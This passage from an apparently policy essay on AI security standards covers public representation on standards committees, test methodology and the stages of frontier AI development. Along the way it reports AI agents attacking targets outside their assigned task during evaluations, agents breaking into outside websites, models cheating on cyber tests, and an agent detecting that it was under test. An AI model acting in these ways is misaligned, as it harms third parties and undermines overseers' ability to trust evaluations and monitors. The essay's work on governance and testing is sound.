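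## How the public can be represented

A weak AI security standard can hurt people who have never used an AI product. Hardly any of them will attend a committee meeting, but someone else could attend on their behalf. Hassabis wants most members of his board to be independent, and FINRA has public governors, but a person can be independent of an industry without speaking for anyone in particular. A public-interest representative has the more specific job of speaking for people affected by AI, and whoever creates that seat has to decide which people it represents.

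### Who "the public" is

Suppose a standard specified how closely developers must monitor conversations for signs that a customer is planning a cyberattack. Users would want privacy and few false alarms. A hospital patient whose records an attacker might steal would want strict monitoring, even if she had never used a chatbot. The workers who read the flagged conversations would care how much disturbing material they had to read each day. Voters might want strict rules but also worry about losing business to foreign developers. People in other countries could suffer the same attacks but would have no say over the officials who approved the standard.

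A consumer organisation could represent users, and a trade union could represent workers. Patients who would be harmed by a future attack are harder to represent, because they don't yet know who they are and can't form an association. Hospitals share some of their interests, but a hospital may want to keep quiet about a theft that patients would want to hear about. A standards body with a single "public" seat would probably give it to an existing organisation, which might leave these patients without a representative.

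### Whether elected governments already speak for the public

Elected politicians have the best claim to speak for voters because they answer to all of them, and they can weigh security against cost, jobs and privacy. Advocacy groups are unelected and have donors and opinions of their own. Giving them seats on a standards committee may only add to the influence of people who have time to campaign. This argument is strong when a legislature settles the important questions and leaves only engineering to the committee.

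The EU's AI Act leaves the standards committee more than engineering questions to settle. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights until it is "acceptable". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) raises the questions of what level of risk is acceptable and how much bias a system may have. If the committee answers them, it makes political choices that voters never see. Elections are also a poor way to object to the level it sets, since people vote on hundreds of issues at once.

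Governments also have interests of their own. The clearest example is the NSA's part in a weakened encryption standard, and a government may also want its country's AI companies to grow quickly. Governments are also not accountable to people in other countries. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health website, the people affected could complain to the Australian government but had no vote in the United States, where OpenAI is based. Elected governments can represent their own voters on the aims of a standard, but they are less reliable on its details and on harm abroad.

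### Comments and advice

In a comment period, anyone can criticise a draft, but the writers can ignore the criticism. Good comments sometimes change the draft anyway. In 2013 NIST planned to reduce a security margin in SHA-3, a method of making a short digital fingerprint of a file, to make the method faster. Cryptographers objected publicly, and NIST dropped the change. But they were specialists whose objections NIST could check, and NIST badly needed their trust that autumn, just after the newspaper reports about the NSA.

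Large numbers of comments have less effect and are easy to fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for about 8.5 million of them to support the repeal, and one college student had generated 7.7 million opposing it. The commission went ahead with the repeal. Businesses also send most of the real comments. In a 2006 study of 40 lesser-known federal rules, Jason and Susan Yackee found that businesses had sent 57% of the comments and public-interest groups 6%.

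In Europe, anyone with an interest in a draft standard can comment on it during the public enquiry through a country that belongs to CEN or CENELEC, even without joining that country's national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ETUC also reports that JTC 21 planned strict time limits for resolving comments on its AI standards. The limits help keep the work on schedule, but they leave less time to consider a complicated objection from someone the committee has never met.

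An advisory seat gives a person earlier and fuller information than a comment period does, but still no power to decide. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 most of the board advised against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced the drones anyway. It paused the project only under pressure from nine members who were publicly resigning.

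### Publicly funded groups

Under its 2012 regulation on standardisation, the EU pays organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers to take part in writing standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it pays an average of €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union group ETUC. The total of about €4.2 million covers work on every kind of product, from toys to lifts, as well as AI.

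None of the four can vote on a European standard, but they have more influence than an observer would. SBS leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That group produced EN 18286, the first standard to take legal effect under the AI Act. ETUC has led a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work.

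ANEC's record on other products suggests that a group without a vote can change a standard. It pressed for years for safer window blinds because cords had strangled small children. Revised European standards in 2014 limited loose cords and required safety devices. The change wasn't due to ANEC alone, since the Commission had also asked for it after reviewing the deaths. It probably helped that ANEC could point to one well-documented danger, whereas a group worried about the theft of model weights would have few past cases to show a committee.

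According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed for the AI committee, JTC 21, to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's requirements on quality management. One expert feared that the standard's definition of risk would let companies weigh people's rights against their own profits. The committee eventually changed course and agreed to go through the text line by line, departing from it where necessary. Public-interest groups had argued in the committee for stronger protection of rights, but the Commission had also ruled the international standard unsuitable. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change was due to the groups and how much to the Commission, which could refuse to approve the result.

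### Votes, citizens' panels and appeals

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives public-interest groups votes. Businesses, environmental groups and social groups, including unions and indigenous peoples' organisations, each hold a third of the voting power. In 2014 members passed a motion from Greenpeace to protect large undisturbed forests, and the council rewrote its requirements to match. Changing the requirements did not ensure that certifiers applied them well, and Greenpeace International left in 2018 because it thought the council was failing to protect forests in some countries.

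A citizens' assembly brings in people without an organisation behind them. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after three sessions over three months (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). AI was among their topics. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which does not commit it to acting on any of them. Most people would not learn how to protect model weights in three sessions, but a panel could sensibly answer the question about monitoring private conversations, which depends more on values than on engineering.

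Anthropic tried something similar in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, but online and without the long discussions of an assembly. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. By the time it released Claude 3 the next year, it had chosen one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, and added it to the ones it used for its own products.

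A right of appeal matters most after a committee has made its decision. In the EU, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard. Germany objected to one for excavators and similar machines, partly because of the standard's rules on what the driver could see. In January 2015 the Commission removed the presumption of conformity from the passage on visibility, which stayed in the standard but lost its legal effect. ANEC and ETUC can't lodge such an objection themselves and would have to persuade a government to do it.

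### Tripartism

Ian Ayres, a law professor and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a stronger role for public-interest groups in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They called it tripartism, because it adds a third party to dealings between a regulator and a company. The group would get all the information the regulator has and take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company. If the regulator failed to act on a violation, the group could take the company to court, with the same legal standing as the regulator.

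The main purpose of representing the public is to make capture more expensive. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by ignoring a rule to keep its model weights on isolated machines, and that persuading the responsible official to ignore the violation would cost $6 million in future jobs and other favours. The developer would gain $4 million. If a public-interest group also saw the inspection report and could sue, and winning it over cost another $6 million, the developer would have to spend $12 million to save $10 million. The official's price would probably rise as well, because the group could prove that the official had seen the violation and done nothing.

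Ayres and Braithwaite thought that some friendly arrangements between a regulator and a company could leave everyone better off. For example, a regulator might overlook a minor breach if the company fixed it quickly and improved its security in other ways. A public interest group that insisted on punishing each breach would ruin such bargains, and companies would stop admitting mistakes. This is partly why they wanted the group to join the negotiations, where it would hear the reasons for a compromise, rather than only go to court afterwards.

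Under their plan, a company could capture the group, or the group's leaders might care more about publicity than safety. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to make groups compete for the seat. No group would own it, so a rival could expose one that had become too friendly or too hostile, and campaign to replace it. This works only if there are rivals, and few organisations can evaluate frontier models. Those that can often depend on the same few foundations or on access that the developers grant. Public funding for two or three competing groups would make the threat of replacement more believable.

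Giving public-interest groups the power to act has worked elsewhere, though slowly. Two American environmental groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency in 2007 to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos from food crops, because of evidence that it harmed children's brains. The agency delayed for years and then refused. The groups sued, a court ordered the agency to act in April 2021, and it withdrew its approval that August. Farm groups then sued in another court, which overturned the withdrawal in 2023. An AI security standard could be revised several times in that period, so a public-interest group would need a quick appeal to a specialist tribunal as well as the right to go to court.

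The European groups on JTC 21 partly have the first two powers, since they see working documents and attend meetings, but they have no equivalent of the third. SAFA's founders have not announced any of the three.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory's 2025 count is still the most detailed public evidence on who writes Europe's AI standards. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so the Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, and added a few from conference pages and other people's posts. Of the 143 people they found, 55% worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

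The sample is large but incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says more than 300, so the researchers found roughly half to 70% of the committee. They saw no reason to think some kinds of member were more likely to be missing than others. That seems optimistic, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and may be keener than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

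In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry was still in the majority. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group had started in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not give the number of replies or a figure for each category.

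Both claims could be true of the same committee. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had described themselves as independent, the corporate share would fall to 38% and everyone else's would rise to 62%. The split therefore depends heavily on whom the consultants work for. They don't have to disclose their clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports claims that large companies hire them to gain a voice in countries where the companies have no office.

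National standards bodies hold the votes, so who sits on their AI committees may matter more. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies supplied more than half the members in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Civil society supplied 4% of the members in France and two of the 89 in Britain. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled employees of one company backing each other's comments from different national delegations.

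These committees have many members, but an official on one of them estimated that 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. One well-prepared consumer expert among those five could have more influence than a dozen engineers who don't contribute. But large companies can more easily pay someone to be one of the five.

### What people want, according to surveys

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Some 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. SCSP wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it is unlikely to have worded the question to favour caution. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far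 more than chose the government or the companies.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% said not far enough, and 21% said too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, who were almost as doubtful about companies. Joint standard-writing would bring together two parties that most Americans distrust, which strengthens the case for including a third.

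Trust also depends on who is regulating. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. This is a problem for an American body that hopes other countries will accept its standards.

All three surveys came before the agent incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since. They also measured broad preferences, so the 72% figure does not show support for a particular design. Someone who wants independent testing may have no view on whether a consumer group should vote on the standard.

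### Time and expertise

Most public-interest experts have to pay for their own travel and hotels, and they compete with people who do this work for a living. An expert from one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents. Experts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) also described the time needed as a barrier, and most of them thought the barriers to meaningful participation by civil society were prohibitive.

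European grants help, but ANEC has to spread its €1.37 million over all the products it covers. A standards body for frontier AI could pay public-interest representatives a salary and give them a small technical staff, which would cost very little compared with training a model. As with the money for writing specifications, no company or minister should be able to cut this funding after a vote they dislike.

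Lack of expertise is a more serious obstacle. A representative who can't follow a discussion of network isolation may vote with whoever explains it most patiently. But the job doesn't always require an engineer's knowledge. Somebody has to ask how many people could die if a safeguard fails, who would compensate victims or their families, and why the pass mark was set where it is. With two or three technical advisers, an intelligent outsider can do this well, as members of juries and hospital ethics committees often do.

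### Access to the text

For decades, people in Europe had to buy most standards, including those that showed how to comply with the law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that these standards were part of EU law, and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests.

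In October 2026 the Commission proposed writing this into legislation. Free online repositories would hold the standards that support EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards fall into this group, Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports. The proposal would also strengthen standards bodies' duty to include civil society. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

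Free access to the final text comes too late for anyone who wants to change it. The European Commission argues that the ruling covers a standard only once its reference is published in the *Official Journal*. On that view, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, but its earlier drafts and the minutes of the drafting meetings never did. The Commission also says that releasing such documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

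Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho took a more cautious view of the ruling in an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission for more openness, as announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

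Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint started the inquiry, wanted rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude AI developers from the committee, along with expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to copy the ban but a weak one for keeping employers' names secret, since an engineer could disclose their employer and continue drafting. Publishing every participant's employer and every consultant's clients would also settle the argument over who makes up the majority.

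### Secret test results

Some information about frontier models should stay secret. A report showing exactly how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and a developer can reasonably keep its network layout private. But if only companies and intelligence agencies see test results, nobody else can tell whether a pass mark is too low.

Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for a FINRA-style body. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings about its own model, and only people with security clearances would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels in place from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. They would also reserve seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, and protect funding for tests of privacy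 and other rights.

A public-interest representative could hold a security clearance. Since 2015, the American court that approves intelligence surveillance has had a panel of outside lawyers, eligible for clearances, whom its judges can ask to argue for privacy. A representative with a clearance could similarly read a frontier model's classified test results and vote on its pass mark. However, she couldn't tell the people she represents why she voted as she did. She could still publish a statement that she disagreed, and the charter could require the standards body to answer it.

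### Whether broad participation weakens a security standard

The case for a small committee is strongest in security. Attackers can change their methods in a week, while CEN and CENELEC take six years on average to produce a standard. Each group that joins a committee brings its own concerns, so a standard meant to stop the theft of model weights may end up with chapters on jobs and copyright. More participants also means more people who could leak a test. A committee that needs everyone's agreement also tends to add something to the standard for each member. In 1999 the cryptographers Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier examined IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, and concluded that its committee had made it too complicated to be properly secure.

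The people who made IPsec complicated were mostly engineers, many of them from technology companies, and included hardly any consumer groups or unions. The worst documented delay over members' interests in JTC 21 also had little to do with civil society. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of the people it interviewed suspected that large companies wanted the delay, though this is unproven. Either way, excluding the 13 civil society members would not have ended the dispute, because companies were pushing for one text and the AI Act required another.

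Outsiders can also make a security standard stronger, as the cryptographers did with SHA-3. A small group with similar jobs is likely to share blind spots, and may treat a risk as acceptable because other people would bear it. Nguyen and colleagues add that the public won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear.

Some decisions are more urgent than others. If attackers find a new way to copy model weights, a few engineers should be able to add it to the tests within days and justify the change afterwards. Lowering a pass mark or exempting a type of developer is rarely so urgent. For those decisions, a standards body could require the votes of its public-interest members and give them a month to consult the people they represent.

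## Which parts of AI research can be standardised

People can standardise only what can be written down and checked. Both are easiest when a company puts a product on sale, so most rules for AI apply at or near release. The UK AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that AI had improved faster than several of the practices for overseeing it, and that some risks were emerging earlier, during development.

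Three weeks earlier, the British prime minister had promised at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. UK AISI drew on three years of testing to decide which new practices and controls developers needed most urgently. It wants to establish best practice with the companies first. This could later inform formal standards, but UK AISI isn't asking to make anything compulsory. Starting with best practice lets engineers find out whether a practice works before a committee writes it into a standard, but a developer in a hurry can ignore it in the meantime.

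### From the training plan to release

Work on a frontier model passes through roughly six stages: planning a training run, training, internal testing, internal use, publication and release. The stages overlap, since developers test a model repeatedly while they train it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the work more simply into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A standard could use reviews like these as checkpoints.

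For the planning stage, a standard could require the developer to write down how much computing power a run will use, what the model will probably be able to do, how staff will protect its weights, and which results would make the developer stop. Few outsiders can observe planning, although a company that rents its chips can't hide the size of a run from the data centre's owner. The EU's AI Act already applies at this stage, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Operations are easy to count, but the count becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

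During training, frontier models often practise as agents on realistic computer tasks, so a model can do damage before it is finished. A standard could specify how to isolate the run, what to monitor and when to shut it down. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, which are meant for any developer, suggest planting "canaries" that reveal when an agent has gained access to something outside its limits, The Vanguard USA reports. Developers should also decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails, and should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting. Company staff could verify all this fairly easily, but outsiders would need access, either granted by the company or required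 by law.

Outside testers can observe some internal testing if they have access to the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Governments can also block access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using some frontier models. By 12 October, UK AISI had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

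A standard for AI testing should also bind the organisations that run the tests. In August UK AISI reported that agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it on targets outside their task. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and their surroundings (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Those changes would make a reasonable first draft of a standard for dangerous tests, especially as several other organisations had similar incidents.

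Employees start using a model once it works, sometimes months before customers can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the risks at this stage. A standard could specify which employees may use the model, what records to keep, and what extra checks apply when the model helps to build its successor. OpenAI already monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. Internal auditors could check compliance. They are company employees, but they normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. California's SB 53 gives the state a limited view from outside by requiring large frontier developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

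Publication covers research papers, code and sometimes model weights. Anyone can see what a laboratory has published, but the laboratory cannot take it back, so a standard would have to require a review beforehand. It could also specify which details of a dangerous method to leave out. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, took the much milder step of asking researchers to describe their work's possible effects on society.

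AI may be making it harder to decide what is safe to publish. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, withholding the code protects much less than it used to. The same day, the institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard for protein models with published weights, but that further training might undo this safeguard. A standard for publishing weights would therefore have to require testing both before and after such training.

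The release of AI models has more rules and more observers than any other part of AI research. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit in November 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but a standard could at least make them comparable.

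### Cihon's case for international standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) was probably the first full case for international standards in AI research. Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, explained why standards for the early stages would be slow to appear. He feared that countries would relax their rules to attract AI companies, and that laboratories racing one another would neglect safety.

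Cihon thought standards could help laboratories trust one another. Suppose two laboratories would each spend three months on safety tests if they knew the other was doing the same. Neither wants to publish its research, because that could help its rival or be dangerous. If both publicly commit to the same testing standard, each learns something about how the other works without seeing its models. Cihon took this idea of partial openness from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cihon also hoped that agreeing on definitions and measurements would lead to stronger agreements, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol. However, a promise gives a rival little reassurance unless somebody checks it, and checking is hard between competitors who distrust each other.

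Cihon's warning about markets depends on why companies follow a standard. They follow the Wi-Fi standard because a device that can't connect is useless. They have no such reason to follow a pollution standard, because they bear the cost and other people get most of the benefit. Each company would rather save its money and let the others comply, so somebody has to reward compliance or punish noncompliance. Rewards can work. Companies sought certification to ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, because they wanted the good reputation that came with it. In 2017 there were more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, even though the process can cost over $100,000 for a single site. Cihon admitted that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems.

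Safety standards for fundamental research face the same problem more severely, because this research is far from any sale. A hospital buying software to read X-rays can ask for a certificate for the software, but it is unlikely to ask whether the developer kept an unrelated experimental model off the internet two years earlier. Cihon therefore thought a safety standard for fundamental research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers and people outside the field. World trade rules encourage countries to use international standards for products, but they would not help here because they don't cover fundamental research.

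When he wrote, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that contributes to ISO and IEC's work on AI, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British one. He recommended that laboratories build expertise in standards and that researchers join the committees. Groups such as the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by AI companies, could become official liaisons. Researchers could also draft some standards independently and later hand them to an international body. He wanted researchers to use standards to spread a culture of safety, and advised starting early, before AI standards became as political as those for 5G phone networks.

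The complaint about attendance has since reversed, and critics now worry that companies have too much influence on the committees. But Cihon was right about research. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), standards bodies had mostly worked on terminology and had only recently started on management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and cover narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

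Companies have written rules for themselves in the meantime, mostly under pressure from governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen promised to publish safety policies. Four more joined later, so the twelve that METR counted make up 60% of those that promised. OpenAI restructured its training systems only after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This fits Cihon's argument, because customers could hardly reward a precaution they didn't know was missing. It also shows that an embarrassing accident can sometimes prompt precautions when the market doesn't, though only after the damage is done.

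### The recombinant DNA rules

Cihon wrote that standards for fundamental research had no precedent. The American rules for recombinant DNA come close, although they began as one country's funding conditions, not an international standard. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they would accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

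About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended that most of the research resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The NIH committee, which also consisted almost entirely of scientists, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to a sealed facility. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including the deliberate release of modified organisms.

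NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. A university that wanted money for this research had to set up a biosafety committee, and a scientist who broke the rules, even abroad, could lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without the approval he needed, and he later lost several grants.

The main gap in the guidelines was private industry. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, started two months before they appeared, and NIH could only ask such companies to follow them. Members of Congress proposed bills in 1977 to make the rules apply to everyone, but none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding there on the advice of a panel of residents. The organisers of Asilomar had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so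 the rules dealt with accidents and hardly at all with deliberate misuse.

NIH's containment levels would transfer to AI fairly well, and the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* follow a similar idea. The funding condition would transfer badly because private companies now pay for most frontier training, and NIH couldn't bind companies through its funding. Universities don't train the largest models, so a government would have more influence over developers if it attached rules to contracts, or to computing power that it supplied, rather than to research grants.

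The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as evidence grew that most experiments were safer than people had feared, and by the early 1980s many needed only simple precautions. This is good evidence that a body can start with strict rules and revise them quickly. But people welcome looser rules, and it would be harder to tighten rules for companies that had already spent billions of dollars on a model.

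### Why test methods should come first

AI developers usually have to test a model to find out how dangerous it is, whereas biologists can often choose a containment level by looking up the organism. Rules for training, internal use and release therefore all depend on test results, and a shared threshold is of little use if two laboratories test differently.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The other used features that OpenAI had designed to help its model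 keep track of information.

Both scores are valid, but the lower one is better for comparing models because they all get the same help. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities. A test that did should probably use the stronger harness, since a capable attacker would. If a standard required safeguards once a model scored 80% but didn't name a harness, a developer could choose one that kept its model below the threshold.

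The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits on how much computing power an agent could use during a test changed its measured abilities and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. A standard test report would therefore have to state the harness, the computing limit, the tools available to the model and any human help it received.

According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the British and American government institutes tested their models differently. An international network of public institutes, which includes both countries, has since begun to address this. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance on best practice in July. In 2024 NIST had already listed shared testing practices and plans for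 responding to incidents as urgent and ready for standardisation. It thought that methods for explaining why a model gives a particular answer needed more scientific work first.

### How sure a test can be

Even with an agreed set-up, a test gives only an estimate. Suppose a standard treats a model as dangerous if it can complete a certain cyberattack in at least 25% of attempts. In 100 independent trials, the model succeeds 30 times. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* is the number of trials, an approximate 95% interval for the true success rate is:

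*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 100, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 21% to 39%. (About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) The 25% threshold lies inside the interval, so the testers can't tell whether the model's true rate is above or below it. If the model succeeded in 300 of 1,000 trials, the interval would be about 27% to 33%, entirely above the threshold. Ten times as many trials make the interval only about three times narrower, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*.

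Long tests are expensive, so a standard also needs a rule for inconclusive results. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 25%, a model with 30 successes in 100 trials needs safeguards, because its true rate could be as high as 39%. If a regulator has to show that the rate is at least 25%, the same model doesn't need them, because its true rate could be as low as 21%. Which rule is fairer depends on who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and statistics can't settle that. The people who might be attacked have as much interest in the choice as the developer.

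The standard should set in advance when testing will stop. Otherwise, a developer could keep adding trials and stop when the result looked good. UK AISI has released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. Results also depend on how many attempts are allowed. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try five times has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

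More trials don't help if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 100 trials were ten tasks repeated ten times each, and the model always solved three tasks and never solved the others. The testers would know a lot about those ten tasks but have only ten observations about cyberattacks in general. For three successes in ten, a formula better suited to small samples gives an interval of roughly 11% to 60%. If the tasks were also much easier than real attacks, or came from a public set that the developer had used in training, the estimate would be misleading however many times the testers ran them. Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent developers from training on them, and in July NIST began a programme that tests models on data it holds back, according to ExecutiveGov.

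A model can also get a high score by cheating, which the AI Security Institute found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, it hasn't shown that it can carry out the attack. Somebody has to read the records of what the model did, or search them with a program, before counting a success.

The opposite problem is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred who its human operator was, and worked out a timeline of some of UK AISI's research. This doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour, but a model that knew it was in a test could hide a dangerous ability or follow rules that it would otherwise break. Running 1,000 trials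 on such a model would precisely measure its behaviour under test, which may differ from its behaviour in real use.

### Whether standards would freeze immature methods

These problems are a good reason to be wary of fixed standards. If experts don't yet know how to measure something, a standard may make everyone use a bad method, and auditors will keep checking for it after researchers have found a better one. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, though a committee can start sooner.

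The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, calls the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature" in its *Issue Brief*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and warns that some new practices for frontier AI may undermine established ways of managing risk.

A standard for monitoring AI systems could become outdated. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) explains that many monitoring techniques are new, that experts poorly understand how well they work, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. OpenAI, for instance, values models that write out their reasoning, because a monitor can then catch a model that states its intention to cheat. If a standard required every developer to monitor written reasoning, companies might keep doing so after the reasoning had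 stopped revealing much.

Supporters of early standards can reply that a standard doesn't have to name a technique. It could require a developer to describe its monitoring, have outsiders attack it, report how many attacks the monitors missed, and repeat the exercise whenever the model changes significantly. A developer could then replace its monitors without waiting for a committee to revise the standard. Standards for reporting incidents don't have to name techniques either. According to National Law Review, the October practices define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. That definition would still be useful if every containment method changed. Britain plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Shared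 definitions would make British reports easier to compare with American ones.

A weakness of such standards is that a developer can perfectly document a useless safeguard. The most important part of the requirement is therefore having outsiders attack the safeguard. This is feasible, because UK AISI already tests the internal monitors of frontier AI companies this way.

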